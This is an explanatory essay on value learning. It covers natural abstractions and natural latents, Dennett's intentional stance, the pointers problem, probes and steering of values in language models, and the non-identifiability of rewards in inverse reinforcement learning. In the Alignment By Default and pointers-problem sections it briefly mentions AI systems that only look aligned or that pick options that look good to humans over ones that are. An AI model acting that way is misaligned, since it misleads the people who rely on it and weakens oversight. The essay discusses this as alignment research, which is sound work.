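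Some of the details a summary drops have no lasting effect on the system, while others do. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 also has a coarse version that merges only two pairs of the 64 possible patterns. Replacing one pattern in a pair with the other makes no difference after a few steps, so the merger is harmless, but it simplifies very little. In the reduction to rule 128, by contrast, the lost details can change the fine pattern arbitrarily far away and arbitrarily far into the future. The coarse forecast is still correct because those changes don't affect which blocks are solid black. Similarly, an extra spike in a brain could change later neural activity without changing a decision, if decisions depend on average firing rates.

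Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes a case closer to everyday abstraction. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic. Black cells are cars, and a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and recording only how many cars each pair holds (none, one or two) gives a coarse automaton with three colours. It omits the exact position of each car, but empty road, moving traffic and jams are still easy to pick out.

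How far do these results answer Wolfram? Rule 146 may be irreducible, but nobody has proved it. The only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could call provably irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. It does have a predictable coarse description, but a nearly empty one. It tracks a single pattern of five cells that rule 110 never produces, and so correctly forecasts that the pattern won't appear. A 14-colour automaton designed by Albert and Culik, also capable of any computation, gave a better result. Its coarse version follows three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. (The original design left part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that cells kept their colour.)

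So irreducibility doesn't rule out useful forecasts, but a predictable coarse description may still leave out what somebody wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld found evidence that almost every automaton has a predictable coarse description at a large enough scale, but many of these are as uninformative as rule 110's. They concluded that the system determines which coarse descriptions obey a rule of their own, and the observer chooses among those according to interest.

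A brain is also much less uniform than a row of identical cells. *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, a review of a philosopher's book on neuroscience, describes billions of neurons, no two exactly the same, and predicts that theories of the brain will never be more than a range of simplifications. If so, a predictor may need one summary of the woman's brain to forecast her hunger and another to forecast what she says about her diet.

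### Why different predictors might keep the same summaries

If observers can choose among summaries, an AI might choose ones that no human would recognise. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect otherwise. According to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, some fairly small summaries are natural in the sense that "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should come to use them. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes abstraction as mostly a feature of how the world is built. It is then a separate claim that minds come to mirror this structure, and that claim could be false even if the world does have good summaries.

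The argument starts from what happens to information on its way from one place to another. *The Telephone Theorem*, one of Wentworth's essays, compares the world to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each player mishears it one time in ten. After n whispers, the chance that the last player hears the original answer is

½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ.

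Suppose players whisper a yes-or-no message down a line, and each whisper has a 10% chance of flipping it. The chance that the message is correct is 90% after one whisper, 55% after ten and less than 51% after twenty, which is barely better than a coin toss. But if players garble the words of a longer message and always keep the number of words the same, the word count survives however long the line is. According to Wentworth's theorem, information passed along a long enough chain either survives perfectly or disappears completely, and the information that survives is carried by quantities that stay exactly the same from each step to the next.

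Most physical detail is lost in noise at a distance. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has effects, but noise swamps them before they reach the mouse in a usable form. The cat's position and direction do make a difference at a distance, so a dog or a robot in the same room would have reason to track both, whatever it was trying to do. A natural abstraction is a summary that many different predictors would arrive at because it holds the information that is relevant far from the system.

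### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one predictor's concept is sure to have a counterpart in another's model. In its setup, two predictors, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with a hidden variable, and their variables may be quite different. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

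The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once you know Λ, seeing one part tells you nothing more about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Both conditions can hold approximately, and the results then hold approximately as well.

In the bent coin example, X₁ is a first batch of 1,000 flips and X₂ is a second batch. The complete record of the first batch trivially meets the mediation condition, because someone who knows it has nothing more to learn from the first batch. It fails redundancy badly, because nobody could reconstruct the order of those flips from the second batch. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch does well on redundancy, since Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves only about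 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. But it fails mediation, because knowing that a batch had 950 heads helps predict the next batch far more than knowing only that it had mostly heads. The bias of the coin passes both tests. Given the bias, the batches are independent, and the bias can be estimated from either batch alone to within about three percentage points.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, then any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the two parts also determines Λ. Bob's variable must contain all the information that the parts share, or it wouldn't explain the whole connection. That shared information includes Λ, because Λ can be worked out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be sure that his variable determines Λ only if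 Λ meets the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible, not that the predictors share a concept. Bob might store all 1,000 flips of the first batch and never work out the bias, even though his records contain it. Wentworth and Lorell add an informal argument for why predictors would think alike. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection, so a predictor that has to pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep the latent and little else. On this argument, limited memory gives predictors a reason to agree that a predictor with unlimited memory would lack.

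The conditions also require Alice and Bob to agree on their forecasts and on how to divide the world into parts, and many pairs of parts have no natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for separate regions of a gas at equilibrium, but it is much less clear whether human values are a natural latent for anything.

### Whether they really do

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds that share abstractions were alike to begin with. Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. A program moves around the grid changing colours, and at the end it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every pixel, but one that has to be short will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the points were instead for white pixels around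 the rim and black ones in the middle, a short program would need "rim" and "middle". The grid is the same in each case, but how a program divides it up depends on the program's memory and goal.

A defender replied to the essay that differences in goals and resources shouldn't matter, and that the hypothesis would be weakened if systems with different goals failed to converge despite each being capable of a wide range of tasks. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions, and a narrow system uses only some of them. Differences in senses matter less as systems become more capable. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they eventually discovered and used them.

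The reply seems right about the game, which hardly tests Wentworth's argument because its pixels start out random and nothing has to travel through noise to reach the player. The halves matter only because of the scoring rule someone chose. Still, some human categories look rather like those halves. The difference between a lapse and a deliberate exception depends mainly on what the woman cares about, and the slice of cake may be the same in both cases. A predictor with other interests might never need the distinction.

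Limited minds must abstract, but they may do so at different levels even when they study the same thing. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe how an engineer can treat a computer chip as a mass of electrons, a set of voltages or an idealised logical circuit. The logical circuit is enough to predict what a program will print, but somebody who wants to know whether the chip will overheat needs a lower-level description. More computing power makes the lower levels practical to use. Even if all these levels are natural and different predictors just pick different ones, an AI that works at one level could lack a ready-made concept that its users rely on at another.

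Chan, Lang and Jenner find the basic idea plausible but the case for it unfinished. One of their objections is that Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables you start from. You can describe the same set of particles by each particle's position, or by the centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Information that seems to be repeated throughout the system in one description may not seem repeated in the other. Wentworth answered that physics gives a reason to prefer variables that belong to small regions of space, since causes act locally. Jenner was tentatively unconvinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a physicist to use.

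Wentworth accepted several of their other points. The theorems available in 2023 applied to infinitely large systems, while minds deal with finite ones. They described what information an abstraction contains but not how a brain or a network would store it. Wentworth had also claimed too confidently that natural abstractions would be small. The 2025 theorem about natural latents partly addresses the first complaint, because it works for as few as two observations and bounds the errors, but it doesn't settle how a mind stores a latent.

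The complaint about the lack of experiments is harder to answer with a theorem. Nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, Chan, Lang and Jenner found no major tests. Wentworth mentioned some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said getting the ideas right came first. Few people are available to run more tests. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

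Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies that compared neural networks for other reasons, and it is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that separately trained image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 study found that some features appeared in one network and not in another. Different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In a 2023 study, networks trained on a problem from algebra learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same sequence.

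Whether networks "converge" also depends on what is compared. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) distinguishes two claims. One, investigated in research on "Rosetta neurons", is that different networks contain individual units that respond to the same patterns. The other, the platonic representation hypothesis, is that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as similar. Two networks could both place cake close to pie and far from bicycles without sharing any such units. This second kind of convergence might be enough for an AI that has to understand what someone means by "cake", but a researcher couldn't rely on finding the concept in the same place in every network.

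Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic about the evidence. They argue that modern networks largely converge, citing the 2024 paper that proposed the platonic representation hypothesis and engineers' success in merging networks. Merging is weaker evidence than it sounds, because engineers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same original, which share most of their training. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. This is good evidence that human minds divide up the world alike, but babies have similar brains and senses.

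A better example is AlphaZero, the chess program. Researchers found concepts in it that human players use, and it can't have copied them from human games because it learned by playing against itself. But it played the same game as people and was trained to win, as human players try to, so *Abstractions are not Natural* would predict agreement in that case too. A stronger test would compare capable systems that learned about the same world while pursuing different goals. Networks trained on human writing are poor subjects for this test because their training data already contain the categories people use.

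## Whether an exact simulation would show what people want

Suppose someone has a perfect simulation of the woman with the diet, though no predictor inside the world could have one. It follows every molecule in her body and her kitchen, and she never hears about it. Its owner can run it forward to eleven o'clock to see whether she eats the cake, then rewind it, put a different cake in the fridge and run it again. After enough runs, the owner would know what she does in any circumstances worth trying. Would the owner also know whether she wants the cake?

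An exact simulation leaves out nothing physical, so if there is a fact about what a person wants, the simulation presumably contains it. But the output is a very long list of the positions and speeds of molecules, with no entries for desires. Someone has to identify some of the molecules as a person and describe that person as wanting things. Philosophers disagree about whether the wants exist independently of that description, or whether the description is only a convenience for observers who can't track the molecules.

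### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Laplace's imagined intellect would predict the whole universe this way, and a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction can fail if something, such as extreme cold, stops the clock from working as designed.

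From the intentional stance, you treat the thing you want to predict as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it has been exposed to. Then you predict that it will act to satisfy those desires, given those beliefs. For people, you start with the desires for survival, food, comfort, entertainment, procreation and the absence of pain. You then add whatever the person believes is good for them or will help them get something else they want. A desire that harms the person needs a special explanation.

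What people say adds a great deal to this list, but Dennett warns that language makes desires look more exact than they are. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, though the customer may have no number in mind. The woman also had to put her request for help with her diet into words, and she may never have decided whether it covered a slice of cake on a Friday.

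The intentional stance might seem to apply to anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing to our predictions. With people, the stance gives predictions we have no other practical way to get. But this test seems to make a person's desires depend on how clever the observer is.

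### The Martian super-physicists

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this worry into an objection. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from the motion of particles. They know days in advance what ink marks will appear on the ticker tape that reports the Dow Jones average. They don't need to think of a stockbroker as wanting anything, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as wanting a warmer room. If people have desires only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics, then someone with a perfect simulation of people would find no desires in it.

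Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone dial and the exact vibrations of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, as could countless other people, without changing what the market did next. Martians who don't see this have failed to see a real pattern. They could calculate separately what would follow from each of these movements. But even with a complete list of particle positions, they would have no reason to group the movements under the abstraction "an order for 500 shares" and leave out a similar-sounding call to order a pizza.

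Dennett's other example is a contest between a Martian and a human. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and the human hears only her side of the call. The caller, someone dear to her, is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks them to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to work out the car's path through every junction, including one where the driver slows down just in time to avoid a crash, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

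Dennett points out a serious flaw in this story. A Martian who enters a contest with a human is already treating that human as someone who has beliefs and wants to win, so it should see Mrs Gardner the same way. He suggests fixing the story by having the human learn the Martian language and compete disguised as a Martian. He also concludes from the flaw that creatures that observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians must have the concept of wanting even if they fail to apply it to us. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could simulate its opponent too, and so would expect the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car got the answer right.

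In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gives a cleaner example, in which anyone can have the Martians' powers. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and anyone can apply it without error. In principle, the cells can form a working computer that runs a chess program, though one calculation for a self-copying machine of this kind gives a size of about 10 trillion cells. From far enough away to see it all, it would look like a hazy glow. An observer who guessed that the glow was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But it would also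 be possible to compute every cell correctly forever, knowing only the rule, and never find out that there was a game.

### When there may be no fact about what someone wants

Dennett calls himself a mild realist. The success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, and so are the patterns that explain it. But the stance doesn't work perfectly, because people forget things, get tired and reason badly. When someone seems to believe contradictory things or to be deceiving themselves, the stance yields no stable interpretation. Dennett holds that there is then no fact about exactly which desires the person has, whereas a stronger realist would say that the person still has a definite set of desires that can't be identified using the stance.

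In a later paper, Dennett makes the case with two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. Both schemes predict her well and they mostly agree, but Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that her suicide would show Brown had been right about her all along. Jones can count the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. If neither scheme has the better record in the long run, and neither observer can improve by learning from the misses, then "nothing deeper would settle the issue". A close look at Ella in her last moments would favour Brown, but it would use details that both schemes had deliberately ignored.

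The owner of the perfect simulation could be in the same position about the cake. On one interpretation, the woman wants to keep to her diet and sometimes gives in. On another, she wants to eat what she likes and also to feel that she is doing something about her weight. Each interpretation might wrongly predict what she does on a few evenings a month. The simulation would predict every evening correctly, but that would not make either interpretation the true one.

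Dennett considered radically different and equally good interpretations of a person "practically negligible", for the same reason that a long coded message rarely has two sensible solutions. This offers less reassurance about the woman's diet, because the two readings of it agree about nearly everything in her life and differ only on the question the grocery assistant has to answer. Her case is also quite close to Dennett's own examples of cases with no clear verdict, such as ordinary self-deception.

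### Desires as states in the head

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger kind of realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his early defence of mentalism, the view that people have mental states that cause what they do. Fodor also thought that the brain encodes beliefs and desires in something like a language. If he was right, some state in the woman's head is her desire for cake, and the owner of the simulation could in principle find it even if she denied having it. Brown and Jones could not both be right about Ella, because one interpretation would match what was in her head better than the other.

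Dennett answers that a neat pattern in behaviour need not come from a neat pattern inside. He illustrates this with two sets of pictures, each showing five black bars with ragged edges. For one set, a program drew exact bars and then added random dots. For the other, a program scattered dots loosely around five centres, and a filter then sharpened the edges. The results look much alike. Dennett suspects that language does similar sharpening in people, turning a tangle of dispositions into "I want to lose weight". He doesn't think this refutes Fodor. In 1981 he even expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, though he denied that it had to.

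Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues against the assumption that the agent is rational. In his example, Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar by the checkout for a minute, then buys it and eats it. Anyone would say that he wanted the chocolate. But if people's desires are the ones they rationally ought to have, he didn't want it. An assistant that inferred desires this way would have trouble concluding that the woman ever wants cake.

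Stich's other example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. The obvious explanation is that he can't do sums in his head yet, and the customer doesn't conclude that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and plays down how far real people differ from it. The "soft line" allows a range of imperfect stances, each with particular faults of memory or reasoning, and uses whichever best predicts a given person. The soft line is better, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did something like it when they added hyperbolic discounting to their model of the diner and the donut shop. Dennett had doubts about the soft line, which he compared to a rule of chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves.

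Stich would drop the ideal. He thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, including our usual failings. This explains why nobody is puzzled by a miscalculated bank balance, but a man who sees the alarm light, remembers the evacuation plan and doesn't think to use it seems incomprehensible. His view is awkward for value learning because a machine has different failings from ours and would have to learn which human ones to expect.

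Stich also argues that whether someone has beliefs and desires depends on what happens inside them. Dennett had conceded that we would be startled to learn that some "people" were puppets under remote control from Mars, and would stop counting them as believers. But the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else, so if having desires were only a matter of being predictable in this way, the discovery should change nothing. This is a good objection, and a perfect simulation would help here, because its owner could look for the receiver that picks up the signals from Mars. Stich accepts that, on his view, if brains turned out not to have the kind of organisation that talk of beliefs and desires assumes, there would be no beliefs or desires.

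### From a model of molecules to a model of values

Even if Fodor was right, the owner of the simulation would still have to find the state that is her desire. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* starts from this problem and gives a reason to think a less exact predictor might solve it.

A molecular model contains people's values only in the way the people themselves do. To use those values, for instance as the target for an AI, someone must also specify which features of the model correspond to them. Wentworth calls this correspondence the embedding of values in the model. Improving the model's predictions wouldn't identify the embedding, because the predictions are already perfect.

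A molecular model of a forest likewise contains every tree but has no list of trees. Yet researchers have found that neural networks trained on ordinary data often represent trees in a simple way, either as the activity of one artificial neuron or as a "direction", a particular weighted combination of the activity of several neurons. Wentworth's explanation is that these networks don't have the computing resources to track molecules, so they rely on natural abstractions. He expected "human" to be one of these abstractions, and thought that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He therefore estimated in 2020 that there was about a 70% chance of a simple embedding of human values.

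If this is right, a perfect simulation is the wrong way to learn what people want. A network too limited to follow every molecule has to form concepts, which someone could then find and use.

Finding the concept would still be hard. Researchers can test a supposed tree neuron on pictures of trees, but they have no agreed set of examples of what people want. Wentworth admitted that researchers don't know what kind of mathematical object they are looking for, and might not recognise it if it were "right under our noses".

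He also described a way to use the concept without finding it. Developers would take a network that already represented human values and train it further on examples of what people want. These examples, always an imperfect stand-in for the values themselves, would have to be good enough to lead the network to its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn exactly how people had produced them. Wentworth wasn't sure that any data could meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple embedding existed. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his estimate for the whole path of about 10% in the short term. He guessed half that in the long term. His main worry was that people would keep whichever systems seemed to work, and so select for systems that looked aligned.

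Wentworth later said that nearly everyone had misread the argument. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and eventually put the probability at 85% or more. He was much less sure about values themselves, because they vary far more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree. But the essay's 70% was for an embedding of human values, so this is a retreat from his earlier position. A network that has the concepts of cake, diet and woman may still have no concept of what this woman wants.

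Cultures can differ in their values without ruling out a general concept of values, just as trees can share a concept despite their different branching patterns. A network might represent the fact that people have values and fill in the details for each person. A reader raised the more damaging objection that a good predictor would also have concepts of what people say about their values, probably a separate one for each of many groups. If the training examples come from what people say, these concepts will fit them better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the path to fail most of the time. An assistant trained on the woman's own statements would probably learn how she talks about her diet.

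Another commenter on *Alignment By Default* doubted that "human values" has a single meaning. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, but nobody could recognise that from ten examples. A language model could easily learn whatever people use the phrase to mean, but the result would be incoherent. The commenter expected that an AI pursuing "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would produce many public displays of virtue and little improvement in the world.

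### The pointers problem

Suppose researchers did find the woman's values inside a model. They would then have to work out what those values are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines a person who chooses whichever action makes

E[u(X)]

as large as possible. Here u measures how good things are by the person's lights, X stands for the things in the person's own model of the world, and E is the average over what the person thinks might be true. Most of what X contains is never directly observed. People see light and hear sounds, and infer that there are trees, friends and illnesses. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables.

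People care about the real state of these things, not their own estimates of it. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may hope that the friend has had a happy life, and will never find out. An AI that convinced them of it would not have given them what they wanted. But the things in a person's model may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts whose happiness the AI could improve. The woman's diet might have the same problem. If she started it to clear her body of toxins that were never there, no change in her body would count as success, although she might well have wanted something else had she known.

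An AI could misjudge what people want if it showed them possible futures and asked which they prefer, although this may seem easier. Wentworth imagines an AI that uses pictures. In one future, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't happen to show it, so the person ranks that future as high as the others. When a picture does show mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead would not help much, because they can't foresee the consequences. Some actions would not even make sense to them, just as genetic engineering would not have made sense to someone in the Middle Ages.

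A perfect simulation of the person doesn't remove this difficulty. A follow-up essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, notes that an AI could use a perfect model of a human to evaluate its options and still pick the ones that look good to humans over the ones that are good. The simulated woman would judge a description of the future exactly as the real woman would, and make the same mistakes.

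Watching what she does wouldn't be enough either. Her choices depend on her estimates, so they can't show how much she cares about things she will never affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet. *The Pointers Problem* makes this point about a perfectly rational agent, so it would hold even if she had no biases.

### Looking for values inside language models

Wentworth's guess that predictive networks would represent values was hard to test in 2020. Researchers have since begun looking inside language models, networks trained to predict text. Many start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) summarises it as ten kinds of motivational goal, among them achievement, benevolence, hedonism, security and tradition, arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values conflict.

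Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used their own list of ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity, rest and satiety. For each value, the language model GPT-4o wrote 800 short passages, half of them about the value, and scored every word fragment from 0 to 6 for relevance. The researchers recorded the internal activity of six open models as they processed these passages, and trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the scores from the activity.

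In all six models, probes trained only on abstract descriptions of a value gave higher scores to concrete stories about that value than to stories about the other nine. One story about curiosity describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but never mentions curiosity. The probes showed the same pattern on written reasoning about decisions.

Zhang and colleagues also used steering, which pushes a model's activity along the direction a probe has found. This changed the models' judgements about concrete events and their choices between two actions, but not their judgements about whether an abstract description concerned the value. The researchers took this to mean that abstract values act as stable anchors. The result might instead reflect how certain the models already were. The researchers excluded concrete events on which a model was nearly certain,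 but an abstract description of curiosity may leave little doubt. The relevance scores also came from one language model, and the outside check on the probes used three others, so the study mainly shows that AI systems agree about which texts concern which values.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether models arrange values as Schwartz's theory does. They used a version of the circle with 20 values and collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. From 200 examples per value they computed a steering direction, in the simplest method by averaging the difference in the model's activity between the two answers. If two values are k steps apart on the circle, the theory predicts that the similarity of their directions will follow

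cos(k × 18°).

The predicted similarity is about 0.95 for neighbouring values and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers compared the predicted and actual similarities for all 190 pairs of values. In the model Qwen3.5-9B, the best steering method gave a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the pairs came in exactly the predicted order and 0 would mean no relation. Using the model's raw activity, without any steering method, gave 0.22. Larger models in the same family generally did better. Steering towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

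A correlation of 0.51 is clear evidence of some shared structure, but much of the arrangement differs from the theory's. The correlation fell to 0.33 in the version of the model further trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use. Kang and colleagues (2025), cited by Abootorabi and colleagues, had models answer questionnaires in various roles and inferred which values influenced which others. The resulting networks differed from the human ones.

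These results support the weaker part of Wentworth's guess, since language models do seem to represent values such as curiosity and security in fairly simple ways. But a model trained on human writing could learn which values go together from how people write about them, so the results don't show whether the models represent what people value or only what they say they value. Neither study looked for a representation of what a particular person wants. A probe for satiety might respond strongly to the woman's diary entry about cake without indicating whether she would rather have skipped the cake.

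Questionnaires given to models do even less to answer this question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used about 31.8 million queries to put questions about values to 106 models in many contexts, and converted the replies into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The scores measure the values the models express when asked, but don't show whether or where the models represent the values of the people they talk to.

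Abootorabi and colleagues also report that steering methods that search directly for a direction that makes a model choose the desired answers produced the intended value about as well as other methods. But the directions they found had almost no relation to Schwartz's circle, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, and their effects on other values were harder to predict. A researcher who checked only the model's answers could not have distinguished these directions from those found by the other methods, which should worry anyone who hopes to find a person's values by trial and error.

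## Whether complete knowledge of behaviour fixes a person's goals

An assistant that can't find the woman's desires inside her head might still infer them from what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to score highly on a given reward function, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing it. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

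The method can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, on Google Maps. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

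But a map can recommend good routes without getting people's reasons right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate a person can use a false reward function, as long as it improves the imitation. Learning the person's goals requires the true reward function, which the grocery assistant also needs.

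Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choice, and some goes away with more data. If there is no cake in the house for a week, an observer can't tell whether the woman likes cake, but might find out the next week. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that remains even when the observer has complete knowledge of a person's behaviour.

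### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's policy, π, which is a complete description of what she does in every situation. It can already predict everything she will do, so it would learn nothing by watching her for longer. Real observers could not know this much, because they see only some situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how many different actions remain possible when conditions change and the observer is unsure how the agent models the world.

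The observer tries to split this policy into two parts. One is a reward function R, whose values here run from −1 to 1. The other is a planner p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner p_π, which produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p_π(R) = π for every R. A person's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

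The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce her behaviour π from some reward function, then the two together explain that behaviour. Her behaviour therefore rules out only planners that cannot produce it from any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Nobody would accept p_π as an account of a person, since it implies that the woman would act the same way whatever she wanted. It is harder to say whether an observer has any principled reason to reject p_π that doesn't already depend on knowing what people are like.

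### Five explanations of the same evenings

Suppose the woman is either tired or rested each evening, and there is always cake in the house. Her whole policy is to eat the cake when she is tired and skip it when she is rested. The table gives five pairs that explain this policy, and what an assistant that believed each one would order.

| Pair | Tired: eat / skip | Rested: eat / skip | How she chooses | What to order |
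|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Best action when rested, worst when tired | No cake |
| (−p, −R) | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Worst action when rested, best when tired | Cake for every evening |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | The same way whatever the rewards | Anything |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always the best action | Cake for tired evenings |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always the worst action | Cake for rested evenings |

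The pair (p, R) is the explanation most people would probably give. She wants to keep to her diet, and tiredness defeats her.

The next pair reverses both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. The two minus signs then cancel, giving −p(−R) = p(R) = π. On this explanation, she hates dieting and does what she wants only when she is tired.

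Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In (p_π, 0) she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action she actually takes and 0 to every other, and the greedy planner p_g always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Together they describe a perfectly rational woman who wants cake when she is tired and doesn't want it when she is rested. Reversing both the planner and the reward function describes a woman who fails at everything she tries.

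All five pairs predict every evening correctly, but they lead to different shopping lists.

How badly could the assistant do by picking the wrong one? Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have earned for her and the reward that it did earn. Write q for the assistant's own policy. Whatever q is,

max_R Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ max_{q′,R} Reg(q′, R).

Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. If, on a single evening, cake is worth −1 to her and no cake is worth 1, an assistant that orders cake has a regret of 2, the largest possible. An assistant that orders none also risks a regret of 2, because the values could be the other way round. If it tosses a coin to decide, its expected regret is at most 1, which is the lowest bound it can guarantee.

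The general argument also works by reversing signs. Let M be the worst possible regret, which some policy has under some reward function. If q falls short of the best policy for that reward function by at least M/2, the bound holds. If q falls short by less than M/2, it beats the worst policy by more than M/2. Reversing the sign of the rewards turns this lead into a loss of the same size, so the bound holds in this case too.

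A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper complained that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017. The bound applies to any assistant that has no idea what to aim for. By the first theorem, that includes an assistant that knows all of this woman's behaviour but assumes nothing about her planner.

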